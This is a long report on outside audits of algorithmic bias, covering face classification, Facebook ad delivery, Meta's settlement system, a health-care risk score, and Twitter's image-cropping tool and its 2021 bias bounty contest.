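All three named companies had improved, most of all on darker women. That pattern alone is weak evidence that publicity caused the improvement, because any general upgrade helps most where there are the most errors to remove, and error rates for lighter men were already below 1 percent. The two added companies provide better evidence. Amazon's error rate for darker women in 2018 was similar to IBM's in 2017, which would be unexpected if the whole industry had simply been getting better. IBM and Microsoft also referred to the audit when they announced their new versions.

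However, nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse starting point. Two companies are also a very small comparison group, and the researchers did not choose them at random. They picked Amazon because it was selling face recognition to police, and Kairos because it had already responded publicly to the first audit, so publicity had reached it too. IBM had its repair ready within weeks of the press coverage, so the private warning, or the prospect of being named, may have mattered more than the coverage. The audit most likely hurried the three companies along, but the design can't show by how much.

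Better scores on these 1,270 faces might not carry over to other faces. The researchers had not given the companies the set, but the companies could rebuild it from portraits on public websites by following the paper's explanation. IBM built its own version and reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker women, while the follow-up found 17.0 percent. IBM's figure was lower because it left out every face on which its software was less than 99 percent confident, whereas the auditors counted them all.

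Fixing gender classification did not fix face recognition, which matches a photograph to a particular person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested how well 189 programs could tell whether two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. In NIST's tests since then, the best programs have made few mistakes overall, although false matches remain more common for some groups than for others. The 2018 figures for gender classification no longer describe the products on sale. IBM left the face recognition market in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop offering gender labels.

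### Auditors as advertisers

When a company advertises on Facebook, it writes the advertisement, sets a budget and chooses who may see it. Facebook then decides which of those people do see it. Each time someone opens the site, it holds an automatic auction among the advertisements aimed at that person, and the highest "total value" wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

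The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely a user is to click on an advertisement or do whatever else the advertiser wants. If Facebook predicts that men are more likely than women to click on an advertisement for lumberjacks, it will show the advertisement to men more often, even if the employer asked to reach everyone.

In March 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development took legal action against Facebook over housing discrimination. Facebook answered that the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's ad delivery system played a part. The company had just settled other lawsuits by agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or postcode. This restriction would be enough only if all the discrimination came from the advertisers.

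Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on advertisements to test whether the platform's predictions can make an ad's audience lopsided. They designed their experiments to remove the many other possible causes one at a time.

The researchers first tested the effect of budget by running one advertisement at daily budgets from $1 to $50, with no restriction by sex. At the lowest budgets more than 55 percent of the people who saw it were men, and at the highest fewer than 45 percent were. This is probably because advertisers compete harder to reach women, so an advertiser with a small budget loses those auctions. An employer could therefore end up with a mostly male audience just by setting a low budget. In later experiments the researchers gave all the advertisements they were comparing the same budget, usually $20 a day.

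They also ran those advertisements at the same hours and aimed them at equivalent audiences. If more men were online that evening, or a rival advertiser was bidding heavily for women, this affected every advertisement alike. To stop copies of an advertisement from bidding against each other, they generated 20 separate lists of a million telephone numbers. Facebook matched about 220,000 users to each list.

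With all this held equal, an advertisement about bodybuilding reached an audience more than 75 percent male, and one about cosmetics reached an audience more than 90 percent female. When the researchers reduced both advertisements to a link to a website, the audience was 48 percent male for bodybuilding and 40 percent male for cosmetics. Adding the text and headline made little difference, but adding the picture restored almost the whole gap.

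Users' reactions could still have explained this. If the first few women to see the bodybuilding picture scrolled past it, Facebook might have responded by showing it to men. To rule this out, Ali and colleagues took five pictures of stereotypical interest to men and five to women and made them 98 percent transparent. Users saw only a white square, but a computer could still read the picture in the file. When the researchers aimed these at all adult users in the United States, the hidden "male" pictures reached audiences that were about 60 percent male, and the hidden "female" ones reached audiences that were about 45 percent male. The visible versions produced nearly the same figures. Users could not have reacted to a difference they could not see, so Facebook must have been classifying the images automatically and choosing audiences accordingly.

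Facebook told advertisers the sex and location of their audience but not its race, so the researchers inferred race from location. Using North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, they uploaded a list of 400,000 white voters from one set of regions in the state and 400,000 Black voters from another. An ad view from the first set of regions then almost certainly came from a white user. They swapped the regions on a second list to cancel out local differences, such as more interest in luxury flats in Charlotte than in Wilmington.

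They used these methods on advertisements for eleven kinds of job, each linked to real vacancies. Advertisements for lumberjacks reached audiences more than 90 percent male and more than 70 percent white, while those for janitors reached audiences more than 65 percent female and more than 75 percent Black. For housing, the Black share of the audience ranged from 51 percent for cheap houses to more than 72 percent for luxury rentals. A neutral advertisement that linked only to Google's home page also had a Black share near the top of that range, so the evidence of unequal treatment is the difference between advertisements that ran side by side, not the 72 percent figure in itself.

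The racial figures for jobs are less reliable than those for housing. To get a larger audience, the researchers ran the job advertisements on a single list without swapping the regions, so some of the racial gap could reflect where people lived. The gap between men and women does not have this weakness. Because the researchers compared all 55 pairs of jobs, they used a much stricter significance threshold than usual, and most of the differences still met it.

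### Two jobs, one set of qualifications

Facebook could still defend these results, because US employment law allows employers to prefer people with the qualifications a job requires. If more men than women on Facebook have worked in forestry, an algorithm based only on experience would also show the lumberjack advertisement mostly to men. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, controlled for qualifications by advertising pairs of jobs that required the same ones but had very different workforces.

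For delivery drivers, the researchers paired the pizza chain Domino's, whose drivers were 98 percent male, with the grocery service Instacart, where more than half were women. They paired the chip maker Nvidia with Netflix, which employed a higher share of women in technical jobs, for software engineers, and a car dealer with a jeweller for sales staff. A person qualified to deliver pizza is also qualified to deliver groceries, so an algorithm that used only qualifications should show both advertisements to the same proportion of women. An algorithm that had learned who usually takes each job would show Instacart's advertisement to a higher proportion of women.

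The comparison works even though an outsider can't know what share of the qualified people online at the time were women. Without discrimination, women should make up that same share of the people who saw each advertisement, apart from chance, so the difference between the two advertisements should be zero. The researchers tested the difference with a two-proportion z-test.

In February 2021 they ran each pair on both Facebook and LinkedIn, and repeated the test on three audiences. The wording and pictures gave no hint of gender, and each advertisement had a budget of $50. LinkedIn reported only the counties where people saw an advertisement, so the researchers again used North Carolina's voter records, this time uploading only men's records from half the counties and only women's from the other half.

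On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant gap that matched the existing workforce. For the sales jobs, z was 11 or more. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine showed no significant gap, and the ninth was just over the threshold for significance. One such result is unremarkable, because nine tests of an unbiased system would produce at least one false positive more than a third of the time.

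LinkedIn's result does not rule out bias. The company withholds figures for any county where two or fewer people saw the advertisement, so in the audience for which the researchers gave details, the viewer's gender was unknown for 31 to 44 percent of views. In the smallest samples, the test would have missed a real gap of less than about seven percentage points more than half the time. Facebook's gaps were far larger than that, so the two platforms behaved differently.

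The advertiser might still have caused the skew unknowingly, because in these first tests the researchers had told Facebook to find people likely to apply, as most employers would. When they told it to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps shrank but remained statistically significant in at least two of the three runs for each kind of job. Facebook was therefore skewing the audience even when the advertiser had not asked for likely applicants, and asking for them seems to have made the skew worse.

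The experiment by Imana and colleagues removed one likely defence, that a skewed audience reflects differences in qualifications, but equally qualified men and women may still differ in their interest in a job. If more women than men want to work for a jeweller, an algorithm that predicts more clicks from women would be correct. Imana and colleagues reply that a tendency to click is not a job qualification, so the law may not accept it as an excuse. But they also acknowledge that it is unclear whether US employment law applies to advertising platforms at all.

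### The settlement and the system Meta built

In 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in housing advertisements and agreed to change how it delivers them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the change as the first of its kind. Meta called the new system the Variance Reduction System and voluntarily extended it to job and credit advertisements.

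The system compares two sets of proportions. The eligible ratio describes the people the advertiser chose to target. For women, for example, it is the share of all advertising views in that audience over the past 30 days that went to women. The delivery ratio is the share of this particular advertisement's views that went to women. The system adds up the differences across all the groups and halves the total:

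variance = ½ × Σ | eligible ratio − delivery ratio |

If the eligible audience is 50 percent men and 50 percent women, but men receive 40 percent of the views and women 60 percent, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10 percent. That is the share of views the system would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. The system shifts views by raising or lowering the advertiser's bid in later auctions. Meta uses the sex that people state on their profiles, and estimates race from surname and postcode. The part of the system that adjusts bids does not receive any individual's race or sex.

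The settlement set targets for the share of housing advertisements that had to stay within a given variance. Among those with at least 1,000 views, 91.7 percent had to be within 10 percent by sex, and 81.0 percent by estimated race. A consulting firm, Guidehouse, checked the results every four months. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the Justice Department's consent, so this was a commissioned audit. Meta gave Guidehouse summary figures, which included nothing about cost. Guidehouse recalculated the variance from them and compared it with the targets. It ran no advertisements of its own and had no access to Meta's internal data, so it could catch errors in Meta's arithmetic but had little means of catching errors in the figures Meta supplied.

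In their 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues ran pairs of campaigns for the same real advertisements, one with Meta's system switched on and one without. They found that the system reduced variance, as Meta had promised, but also raised the cost of reaching each person. The same budget therefore reached fewer people, and some who would otherwise have seen an advertisement for a flat or a job did not.

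They also found that Meta could meet the targets without helping anyone, for reasons that lie in the settlement's own terms:

- The targets count views, not people. If 600 men each see an advertisement once and 100 women each see it six times, the views are perfectly balanced, although 86 percent of the people reached are men.
- Meta may level down. An advertisement with 600 views by men and 400 by women becomes balanced if Meta removes 200 of the men's views, which gains the women nothing.
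- An advertisement with a thousand views counts as much as one with a million. Meta could therefore correct many small campaigns and leave the largest alone.

The terms allow these things, but the list is not evidence that Meta did them deliberately. The higher cost was avoidable. Imana and colleagues tested an alternative that split an advertisement's budget, and it reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less.

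Court oversight of the settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the two sides extended it, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or report on them, and tests by outsiders posing as ordinary advertisers would be the main way to find out whether the old gaps returned.

### A health-care program that predicted the wrong thing

The Facebook experiments used only figures that any advertiser could obtain. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program of the kind US health systems use to identify patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. No customer or member of the public could have seen this program's fault. It was typical of the programs used across the industry, and similar ones affected millions of patients.

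The researchers had patients' risk scores along with their medical records. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The program predicted the cost of a patient's care, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally ill white patients. The program therefore scored them as healthier than they were.

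Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. For a fixed number of places, this means the fault was excluding more than half of the Black patients who should have qualified.

An outside auditor able to query the program freely, as Buolamwini and Gebru queried the face software, could have entered pairs of invented patients who differed only in race. A program that takes no account of race would have given both the same score and passed the test. The bias was in the link between past spending and illness among real people, and an auditor who invents the patients also has to invent that link.

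Real scores would not have been enough either. An auditor with a list of scores by race could have calculated that 17.7 percent of the chosen patients were Black. But that figure is too low only if Black patients made up more than 17.7 percent of those who most needed help, and a list of scores doesn't show who needed it.

Even an auditor who compared predictions with outcomes, as ProPublica did for COMPAS, could have found no bias in the program by choosing the obvious outcome. The program predicts cost, so the obvious outcome to check is cost. It would meet Northpointe's standard if Black and white patients with the same score had the same average cost. It could meet that standard at every score and still fail it when the outcome is illness, which is what matters to patients.

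A program might correctly predict that two hypothetical patients will each cost $8,000 next year. One is white, has two chronic illnesses and sees a specialist for both. The other is Black, has four, and rarely gets an appointment. They receive the same score, but the second patient needs far more help. To discover this, an auditor needs each patient's score linked to a measure of health that does not depend on spending. Unlike the court files that ProPublica used, medical records are confidential, so such an audit depends on a hospital or insurer willing to share them.

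Medical records miss illnesses in people who never get an appointment. If Black patients have less access to care, their records probably leave out more of their illnesses. In that case, the true gap in health between Black and white patients with the same score was wider than the records showed.

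## From security bug bounties to Twitter's bias bounty, 2018 to 2021

The researchers who tested Google, Facebook and the makers of face software did so uninvited, and Sweeney published under threat of legal action. By contrast, Google, Starbucks, the US Department of Defense and hundreds of other organisations run bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who find security flaws in their software and report them under published rules. In 2018, researchers began proposing that companies pay for reports of bias in the same way. Twitter was the first to try this, in a one-week contest in 2021.

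### How a bug bounty works

A company first publishes the scope of its programme, which lists the websites, apps or devices outsiders may test and the kinds of flaw it will pay for. Suppose a researcher then notices that changing one digit in a shop's web address brings up another customer's invoice. In the process described in *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), the researcher submits a report, and a reviewer checks that the flaw is real and in scope, a step security staff call triage. The company then repairs the flaw and pays a reward, which is larger for more serious flaws. Reports that are invalid, out of scope or trivial earn nothing. Many companies run their programmes through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd.

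The rules also limit how people may test. X, as Twitter is now called, disqualifies a report if the researcher looked at other users' private information, so the researcher in the example would have to demonstrate the flaw with two accounts of their own. X pays only the first person to report a flaw, and only if that person has not made it public before X closes the report.

That last condition is a form of coordinated disclosure, which Buolamwini and Gebru borrowed for their audit of face software. It gives the company time to fix the flaw before criminals learn of it. It also gives the company some control over when the public finds out, and sometimes over whether it does. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group whose researchers studied bug bounties as a model for reporting algorithmic harm, found that companies typically have a right to keep reports secret. The platforms earn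 their money from these companies and tend to side with them on whether to release a report.

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, asked bug hunters about the benefits and difficulties of their work. In a first survey, 56 listed them; in a second, 159 rated how much each one mattered; and 24 then gave interviews. Money and the chance to learn were the most important benefits, while reputation was among the least important. The worst difficulty was communication, such as companies that did not reply or that disputed a report. Higher pay seems to bring better reports. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) found in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* that Google received more high-value bugs when it raised its rewards. Some came from experienced researchers who had switched to the better-paid flaws, and some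 from skilled newcomers.

But a hunter whose report arrives second, or fails triage, is not paid for the work. Ellis and Stevens interviewed more than 40 bounty workers and security experts for *Bounty Everything*, which, according to the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, warns against "relying on vulnerable workers to fix vulnerable systems". In *Hacking the Law*, Elazari (2018) surveyed the terms of bug bounties and found that some left hackers open to lawsuits or prosecution, when those terms could simply have authorised the testing.

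Bug bounties also create work for companies. The 13 programme managers interviewed for *The platformization of cybersecurity* had to attract good hackers, sort through large numbers of reports, find the colleague responsible for each faulty product and negotiate with hackers over when to publish. They still thought the effort worthwhile. Spam has since become such a burden that *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) examines how platforms' defences against it affect companies' profits.

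### Proposals to pay for reports of bias

A few months after the survey of bounty terms, the same legal scholar, writing as Elazari Bar On, proposed an "Algorithmic Bug Bounty" in *We Need Bug Bounties for Bad Algorithms*. Auditors of algorithms often use scraping and sock puppets, which, like security researchers' methods, can expose them to liability under US anti-hacking law. Security researchers had gained some protection without a change in the law because companies had found it worthwhile to pay them rather than sue. Elazari Bar On wanted a similar market for "bias bugs", open to ordinary users as well as experts, on the principle that flaws are easier to find when many people are looking.

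Elazari Bar On admitted that this market would take years to develop, because a biased algorithm cost a company far less than a large data breach. Companies might start with programmes that paid nothing, or invite only a few researchers. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025), a survey of the field, traces the idea to this article and one other from 2018.

Some companies already offered bounties for problems other than security flaws. Facebook and Google offered them for data abuse, meaning the misuse of personal information, and Rockstar Games for errors in the software that flags players as cheats. A reviewer can confirm the invoice flaw by changing the digit and looking at the screen, but to confirm data abuse, the reviewer has to find out what somebody did with the data and whether the rules allowed it. Reports of bias are also hard to confirm, because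 people disagree about what counts as unfair.

In April 2020, Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors recommended in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that AI developers try out bounties for both bias and safety problems. They argued that people outside a company had too little incentive to look for such problems and no formal way to report them. One of the co-authors, Rubinovitz, had explored the idea earlier. As Kucenko and colleagues summarise the proposal, a company would have to settle six matters before it opened a programme:

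- how much to pay for problems of different severity
- how to invite and judge reports
- how soon to disclose the problems
- what reporting tool to give users
- how to make repairs
- how to avoid rewarding the wrong behaviour

Brundage and colleagues also suggested paying for useful information about problems that nobody could yet fix. They expected bounties to increase scrutiny, but not to find every kind of problem or to make a system trustworthy on their own.

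In early 2021 Deborah Raji, a co-author of the follow-up audit of face software, suggested bounties for finding bias in face recognition, Biometric Update reported. By then, Twitter users had spent a weekend testing one of the company's algorithms without pay.

### Users test Twitter's cropping tool

When someone posted a large photograph on Twitter, other people saw only a cropped preview until they clicked on it. From January 2018 Twitter chose the crop with a saliency model, a program trained on recordings of people's eye movements to predict where people will look first. The model scored each point on a grid, and the software cropped the picture to keep the highest-scoring point in view.

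On 18 September 2020, Colin Madland, a white doctoral student, posted screenshots of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter to show that the video service Zoom did not detect his colleague's face. Twitter's preview showed only Madland, even when he swapped their positions. The next day another user, Tony Arcieri, posted a tall picture with Senator Mitch McConnell at one end and Barack Obama at the other. He left enough white space between them that the preview could fit only one face, and it showed McConnell regardless of which man was on top.

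Other users copied and varied this design. They held the size of the faces and the background colour constant, according to Gizmodo (2020). Masters of Media's *Who gets previewed?* (2020) describes a user who paired two photographs of Michael Jackson, one showing him with lighter skin. The preview showed the lighter one, and still did after a program had distorted both faces beyond recognition.

Swapping the faces' positions rules out the explanation that the model was simply selecting the top of the picture. But McConnell and Obama differ in many ways besides race, as do the paired testers in housing audits. People were also more likely to share striking results than dull ones. Vinay Prabhu, a machine-learning scientist, ran a more systematic test with 92 pairs of standardised portraits, and the preview showed the Black face in 52 of them. If either face were equally likely to be shown,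 a split at least this uneven would still occur about a quarter of the time, so his result neither confirmed nor ruled out the bias.

Shen and colleagues call this kind of investigation "everyday algorithm auditing", and other researchers call it user-driven auditing. People notice something wrong in a system they already use and investigate it together without being asked. Shen and colleagues divide this into four phases: someone notices a problem, others hear of it, people propose and test explanations, and sometimes the provider makes a change. In other cases they studied, small businesses investigated whether the review site Yelp was biased against those that did not buy its advertising, and Booking.com users examined how the site calculated hotel ratings after the figures did not match their expectations.

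Most of the people who took part in the Twitter case did not test anything. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, collected 17,984 tweets from four such cases, including the cropping one and complaints that the Apple Card gave husbands higher credit limits than their wives. They sorted 1,800 tweets by hand and trained a program to sort the rest. Some tweets proposed explanations or supplied evidence, and others put the problem in its social or technical context. Many others passed the news on or expressed anger, which Li and colleagues call amplification and escalation. They conclude that these two kinds were especially important in getting companies and authorities to respond. However, they chose cases that were already well known and had no comparison group of complaints that nobody noticed, so their study can't show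 how much the amplification mattered.

User-driven auditing also depends on users noticing that something is wrong. This is harder with search results than with a cropped photograph, because users know what was cut from a photograph they posted but can't see what is missing from a list of results. For *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues held three workshops in which 21 people audited a search engine built for the purpose. The participants compared results from a simple keyword-matching program and from a neural network that took account of meaning. For the query "famous doctor", the keyword program put few relevant pages near the top, and the neural network did far better. They raised concerns that standard measures of search quality don't capture, including how results portray groups of people and what readers come to believe.

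The researchers had also deliberately manipulated one of the rankings. Participants missed some of the manipulation because they had come to trust the neural network and checked its results less carefully. The sample was small and recruited through one university, so the study can't show how often this would happen elsewhere. But it suggests that users may find fewer faults in a system as its ordinary results improve, even if the remaining faults are serious.

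### Twitter measures the bias

Twitter first responded to the complaints by saying it had tested the model for bias before release and found none. It described the test in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). Its staff had made four comparisons, including white with Black faces and men with women. They ran 200 trials of each, putting two faces in one picture in random order and recording which face the model scored higher.

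Two hundred trials were too few. At that sample size, a split has to reach about 57 to 43 to be statistically significant. If the model really chose white faces 54 percent of the time, the test would have missed the bias about four times in five. Twitter would have needed about 1,200 trials to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that bias.

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), who worked at Twitter, reported a much larger internal audit in *Image Cropping on Twitter*. They took photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that also records people's sex and ethnic group, and divided them into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They then drew one photograph at random from each of two groups, joined the photographs side by side and recorded which contained the highest-scoring point. They repeated this 10,000 times for every pair of groups. If the model favored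 neither group, the point would fall in each group's photographs half the time.

| Comparison | Chosen more often | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women, 58% | 0.72 |
| White and Black people | White people, 54% | 0.85 |
| White women and Black women | White women, 57% | 0.75 |
| White men and Black men | White men, 52% | 0.92 |
| White women and Black men | White women, 63.5% | 0.57 |

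The racial gap was much wider among women than among men, so combining the sexes hides part of the pattern, as it did with the face software. The margin of error was plus or minus one percentage point, so chance in the pairing does not explain any of these results. But the 10,000 trials reused the same few thousand photographs, and the smallest group contained only 213 people. The margin therefore applies to this collection of celebrities, and we can infer little from it about other people's pictures.

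Shen and colleagues say Twitter's earlier test failed because users posted pictures in ways the company had not expected. A simpler explanation is that the test had few trials. Both of Twitter's tests put two faces in one picture, as the users had done, and compared the faces' scores, and the test with 50 times as many trials found a bias. The two tests also used different photographs, so the number of trials may not be the whole reason.

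Yee and colleagues then looked for the cause. When they scored each photograph separately instead of joining the pairs, the preference for white men became a preference for Black men, and the preference for white women shrank. The scores evidently depended on the whole picture. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out more. Prabhu's portraits had white backgrounds, and his results leaned slightly the other way. Yee and colleagues call this explanation speculative and say it would not excuse the disparity. They also blame the rule of always cropping around the single highest-scoring point. Two people in a photograph may have almost identical scores, but the software picks the same one every time anybody posts it, so a tiny difference in scores determines what everyone sees.

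Users had also complained that the tool cropped pictures of women to their bodies. Yee and colleagues checked 100 pictures of each sex and found that the crop missed the head in at most three of each hundred, usually because the model had picked out something like the number on a sports shirt. In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane ran Twitter's published code on 336 full-length photographs of women standing in front of logo-covered walls at red-carpet events. The code cropped 138 of them, or 41 percent, to the body. The share ranged from 19 to 79 percent across events.

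The two results are compatible. In both studies, the highest-scoring point in the badly cropped pictures was often on lettering or a logo, and red-carpet photographs are full of logos. It made little difference to the women pictured whether the model had picked out their bodies or a sponsor's name. An auditor who tested only typical portraits would have concluded, as Twitter did, that there was no problem. Google's cropping tool cut off part of the face in only three of the same 336 pictures, and Apple's model in none. Prabhu and colleagues warn that testing one kind of photograph cannot show which company's tool is better overall.

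Twitter had begun to show photographs of standard proportions uncropped in its phone apps by the time it published the analysis in May 2021. The model was still used for photographs of unusual shape and on Twitter's website. Twitter's post *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) concluded that cropping is "a decision best made by people". Equal selection rates would not have changed that conclusion, because the software would still have decided how people appeared in their own posts.

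### A contest with a week to enter

Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, had thought of a bias bounty three years earlier at DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference. In June 2021 her team received an invitation to propose events for that year's conference and had about four weeks to organise a bounty, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes*. The cropping tool was a convenient subject because Twitter had already published the tool's code, which eased worries about trade secrets.

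Twitter (2021) announced the contest as the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty. It ran from 30 July to 6 August, and anyone with a HackerOne account could enter. Twitter released the saliency model again, along with the code that turned its scores into a crop. Entrants could put in any picture and see a map of the model's scores as well as the final crop. With only black-box access to the site, they would have seen just the crop. But according to a conference article by Lopez, which Kucenko and colleagues summarise, entrants couldn't see how the model arrived at its scores.

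Each entry included a written account of the harm, why it mattered, how the entrant had found it and what score the entrant thought it deserved, along with the code and pictures needed to reproduce the result. The organisers found it hardest to decide how to compare entries. In security, Yee told Tech Brew, the question is "pretty black-and-white", because a hacker either gets in or does not. For bias, the judges needed a rubric specific enough to rank the entries but broad enough to cover harms the organisers had not thought of.

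Under the rubric, an entry first earned points for its type of harm. Harm from ordinary pictures counted for more than harm that someone could cause with a doctored picture. Within each category, insulting, stereotyping or under-representing people counted for more than damage to their reputation, mental health or income. The judges then raised or lowered these points according to several other criteria:

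- how severe the harm was, and whether the entrant had measured it across more than one trait, such as race and sex together
- how many users it affected
- how likely it was or, for doctored pictures, how easily someone could cause it
- how well the entrant justified the method and the importance of the harm
- how clearly the entry demonstrated the risk
- how creative it was

Eight entries had arrived by the evening of the last day, and about four times as many by the next morning. The team had less than 48 hours to read and grade them before the four judges, one of whom was Twitter's head of security, chose the winners. The five prizes totalled $7,000. The organisers also improvised a list of honourable mentions for entries that scored too low to win but contained important findings.

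Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at the Swiss university EPFL, won the first prize of $3,500. Twitter's audit had compared groups that its staff chose in advance. Kulynych instead wrote a program that altered a face to raise its saliency score, then looked at what had changed. The faces tended to become younger, slimmer, lighter-skinned and more stereotypically feminine. This method can reveal a preference that nobody thought to test, such as the one for slimness, but when several features change at once, it is harder to tell how much each contributed to the higher score.

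The company Halt AI won the $1,000 second prize by testing photographs of groups. The model rarely selected people with white hair and tended not to select people in wheelchairs. Roya Pakzad, a researcher on technology and human rights, won the $500 third prize by testing memes with text in both English and Arabic. The model was more likely to select the English text.

The organisers gave two further prizes of $1,000 each. The prize for the most innovative entry went to a test that found the model favoured emojis with lighter skin. The prize for the entry most likely to apply to other systems went to an anonymous entrant who showed how to manipulate the crop. Twitter described the technique as adding simple padding around a picture, while Engadget described it as adding almost invisible pixels.

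Other tests of the model found harms that few people would have anticipated. One entrant found that it picked out the last panel of a comic strip, which gave away the joke. Verő, in *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, tested for class bias using photographs of homes and possessions labelled by household income, and found that the model favoured cheap rooms but expensive objects.

Several entrants independently reported similar harms. A security bounty would pay only the first of them, because the company learns nothing new from a second report of the same flaw. A second report of bias is still useful evidence, especially when it uses a different method. Kulynych altered single faces and Halt AI tested group photographs, and both found that the model favoured younger people, so the result is unlikely to come from a quirk of either method.

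### Small prizes and a safe target

The organisers thought the contest had found a wide range of problems quickly, and a member of Twitter's team said at the awards ceremony that it would have taken the company a year to find them all. Chowdhury told Platformer that companies usually hear only from the loudest critics, while many affected groups have no contacts inside them. Twitter reported entries from universities, companies and individuals around the world, some without expertise in machine learning. It said the entries also covered groups that its own audit had not, including veterans and religious groups. The company planned to use the rubric in its internal risk assessments. It also warned that much of the bias probably came from the public eye-tracking data it had trained the model on, so other companies that used the same data might have the same problem.

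The Algorithmic Justice League thought the contest could be valuable but criticised its design. Twitter neither paid nor credited the people who first reported the problem in 2020, whose work had led to the contest. It also never published the winning entries' scores, so nobody could see how the judges had applied the rubric or confidently adapt it for another contest.

The most serious objection was to awarding points for the number of people affected. Sasha Costanza-Chock, the group's research director, said that small groups often suffer the worst harm from algorithms. Someone who expected to score higher by studying a large group would have less reason to look for bias against trans people, for example. The rubric also gave points for severity, which might make up for a small number of victims. The second prize doesn't show whether it did, because the entry covered both wheelchair users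 and older people, a much larger group, and without the scores nobody can tell which finding earned the prize. Nobody can tell from the winning entries which subjects people decided not to study, either.

The Algorithmic Justice League also considered the cropping tool a safe choice. Users and Twitter's own staff had already exposed its faults, the company had partly withdrawn it, and its code was public, so Twitter had few secrets to protect. Kayser-Bril called it "a relatively unimportant algorithm" in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, and said anyone could already test it by posting pictures from a dummy account. The algorithms that ranked posts and chose advertisements remained closed. Lopez argued that the contest let Twitter appear transparent and collect research from mostly unpaid contributors.

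Kayser-Bril calculated that $7,000 was about two weeks' pay for a software engineer. About 25 entrants received nothing, even if they had found a new bias. The winners received $1,400 on average, while a typical security bug earned more than $10,000 by his figures. He argued that companies pay that much for security because customers care about it and the law makes companies disclose data breaches. But the people harmed by a biased algorithm are often not the company's paying customers, and the agencies that enforce discrimination law have neither the money nor the skills to test algorithms. France had set up a central team of about twenty people to help its regulators test them, but companies were releasing new algorithms much faster than regulators could learn to check them. Kayser-Bril therefore wanted regulators to press companies hard enough that they would pay bounty hunters properly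 and open more important systems to them.

Press coverage gave companies another reason not to copy Twitter, because the headlines were about its algorithm's racism and ageism rather than its openness in inviting people to look for bias. Chowdhury had hoped to make the contest a permanent programme, but Twitter never held another public bias bounty. A market research firm had predicted that many large companies would offer bias bounties in 2022. Non-profit groups and the US Department of Defense held later contests, but when Kucenko and colleagues searched in November 2024, they found no other company that had offered a bias bounty on its own AI system.

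## Bias bounties after Twitter: contests and an algorithm for checking claims, 2022 to 2024

Anyone who wanted to repeat Twitter's contest had to decide whom to admit, what to pay and when entrants could publish. In January 2022 the Algorithmic Justice League published a report on what organisers could learn from bug bounties about these decisions. According to AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022), the report draws on interviews with experts and practitioners, a review of earlier research and a study of how the security industry handles reports of flaws. Raji and Buolamwini, two of the five people who wrote it, had tested the face software.

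### The choices in designing a bounty

The report describes any bounty programme by a handful of choices, which it calls design levers.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Target | Only organisations that have agreed to receive reports, or any organisation |
| Pay | No money, a bounty for each new finding, a temporary contract or a salaried job |
| Disclosure | Researchers publish after a set time without needing approval, publish on an agreed schedule, or never publish |
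| Participation | Anyone, or invited researchers only |
| Management | A bounty platform, the organisation itself or a mixture |
| Duration | Permanent, or for a limited period |
| Scope | A few systems and kinds of flaw, or all of them |
| Access | "Closed box" (only what the public can use) or "open box" (extras such as source code) |

These choices involve trade-offs, as François and Costanza-Chock (2022) stressed in their talk *Neither Band-Aids nor Silver Bullets*. A bounty costs an organisation little when nobody finds a flaw, but it also pays nothing for a careful test that finds none. An audit that finds no gap between two groups can be useful evidence, so a programme that pays only for bias will collect a one-sided record. A contract pays for either result but makes the researcher depend on the organisation for work.

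The choice of target matters even more, because a company running its own bounty can exclude any system it doesn't want tested.

The report reached five conclusions:

- Companies had begun to extend bounties beyond security, but nobody had established good practice for doing so. Corellium, for instance, had set up a programme to find phone software whose privacy protections fell short of its makers' claims.
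- A bounty is only one part of the work. A company also needs staff and procedures, which the report calls "digestive systems", to assess reports of harm and act on them.
- People who research algorithmic harm need shared tools and teaching materials, and these should also suit people from outside computer science.
- Organisers have to work at recruiting a diverse group of researchers and community advocates, and must pay them fairly.
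- Researchers who test companies without an invitation need more protection, and programmes should guarantee some form of public disclosure.

### Five programmes and what they found

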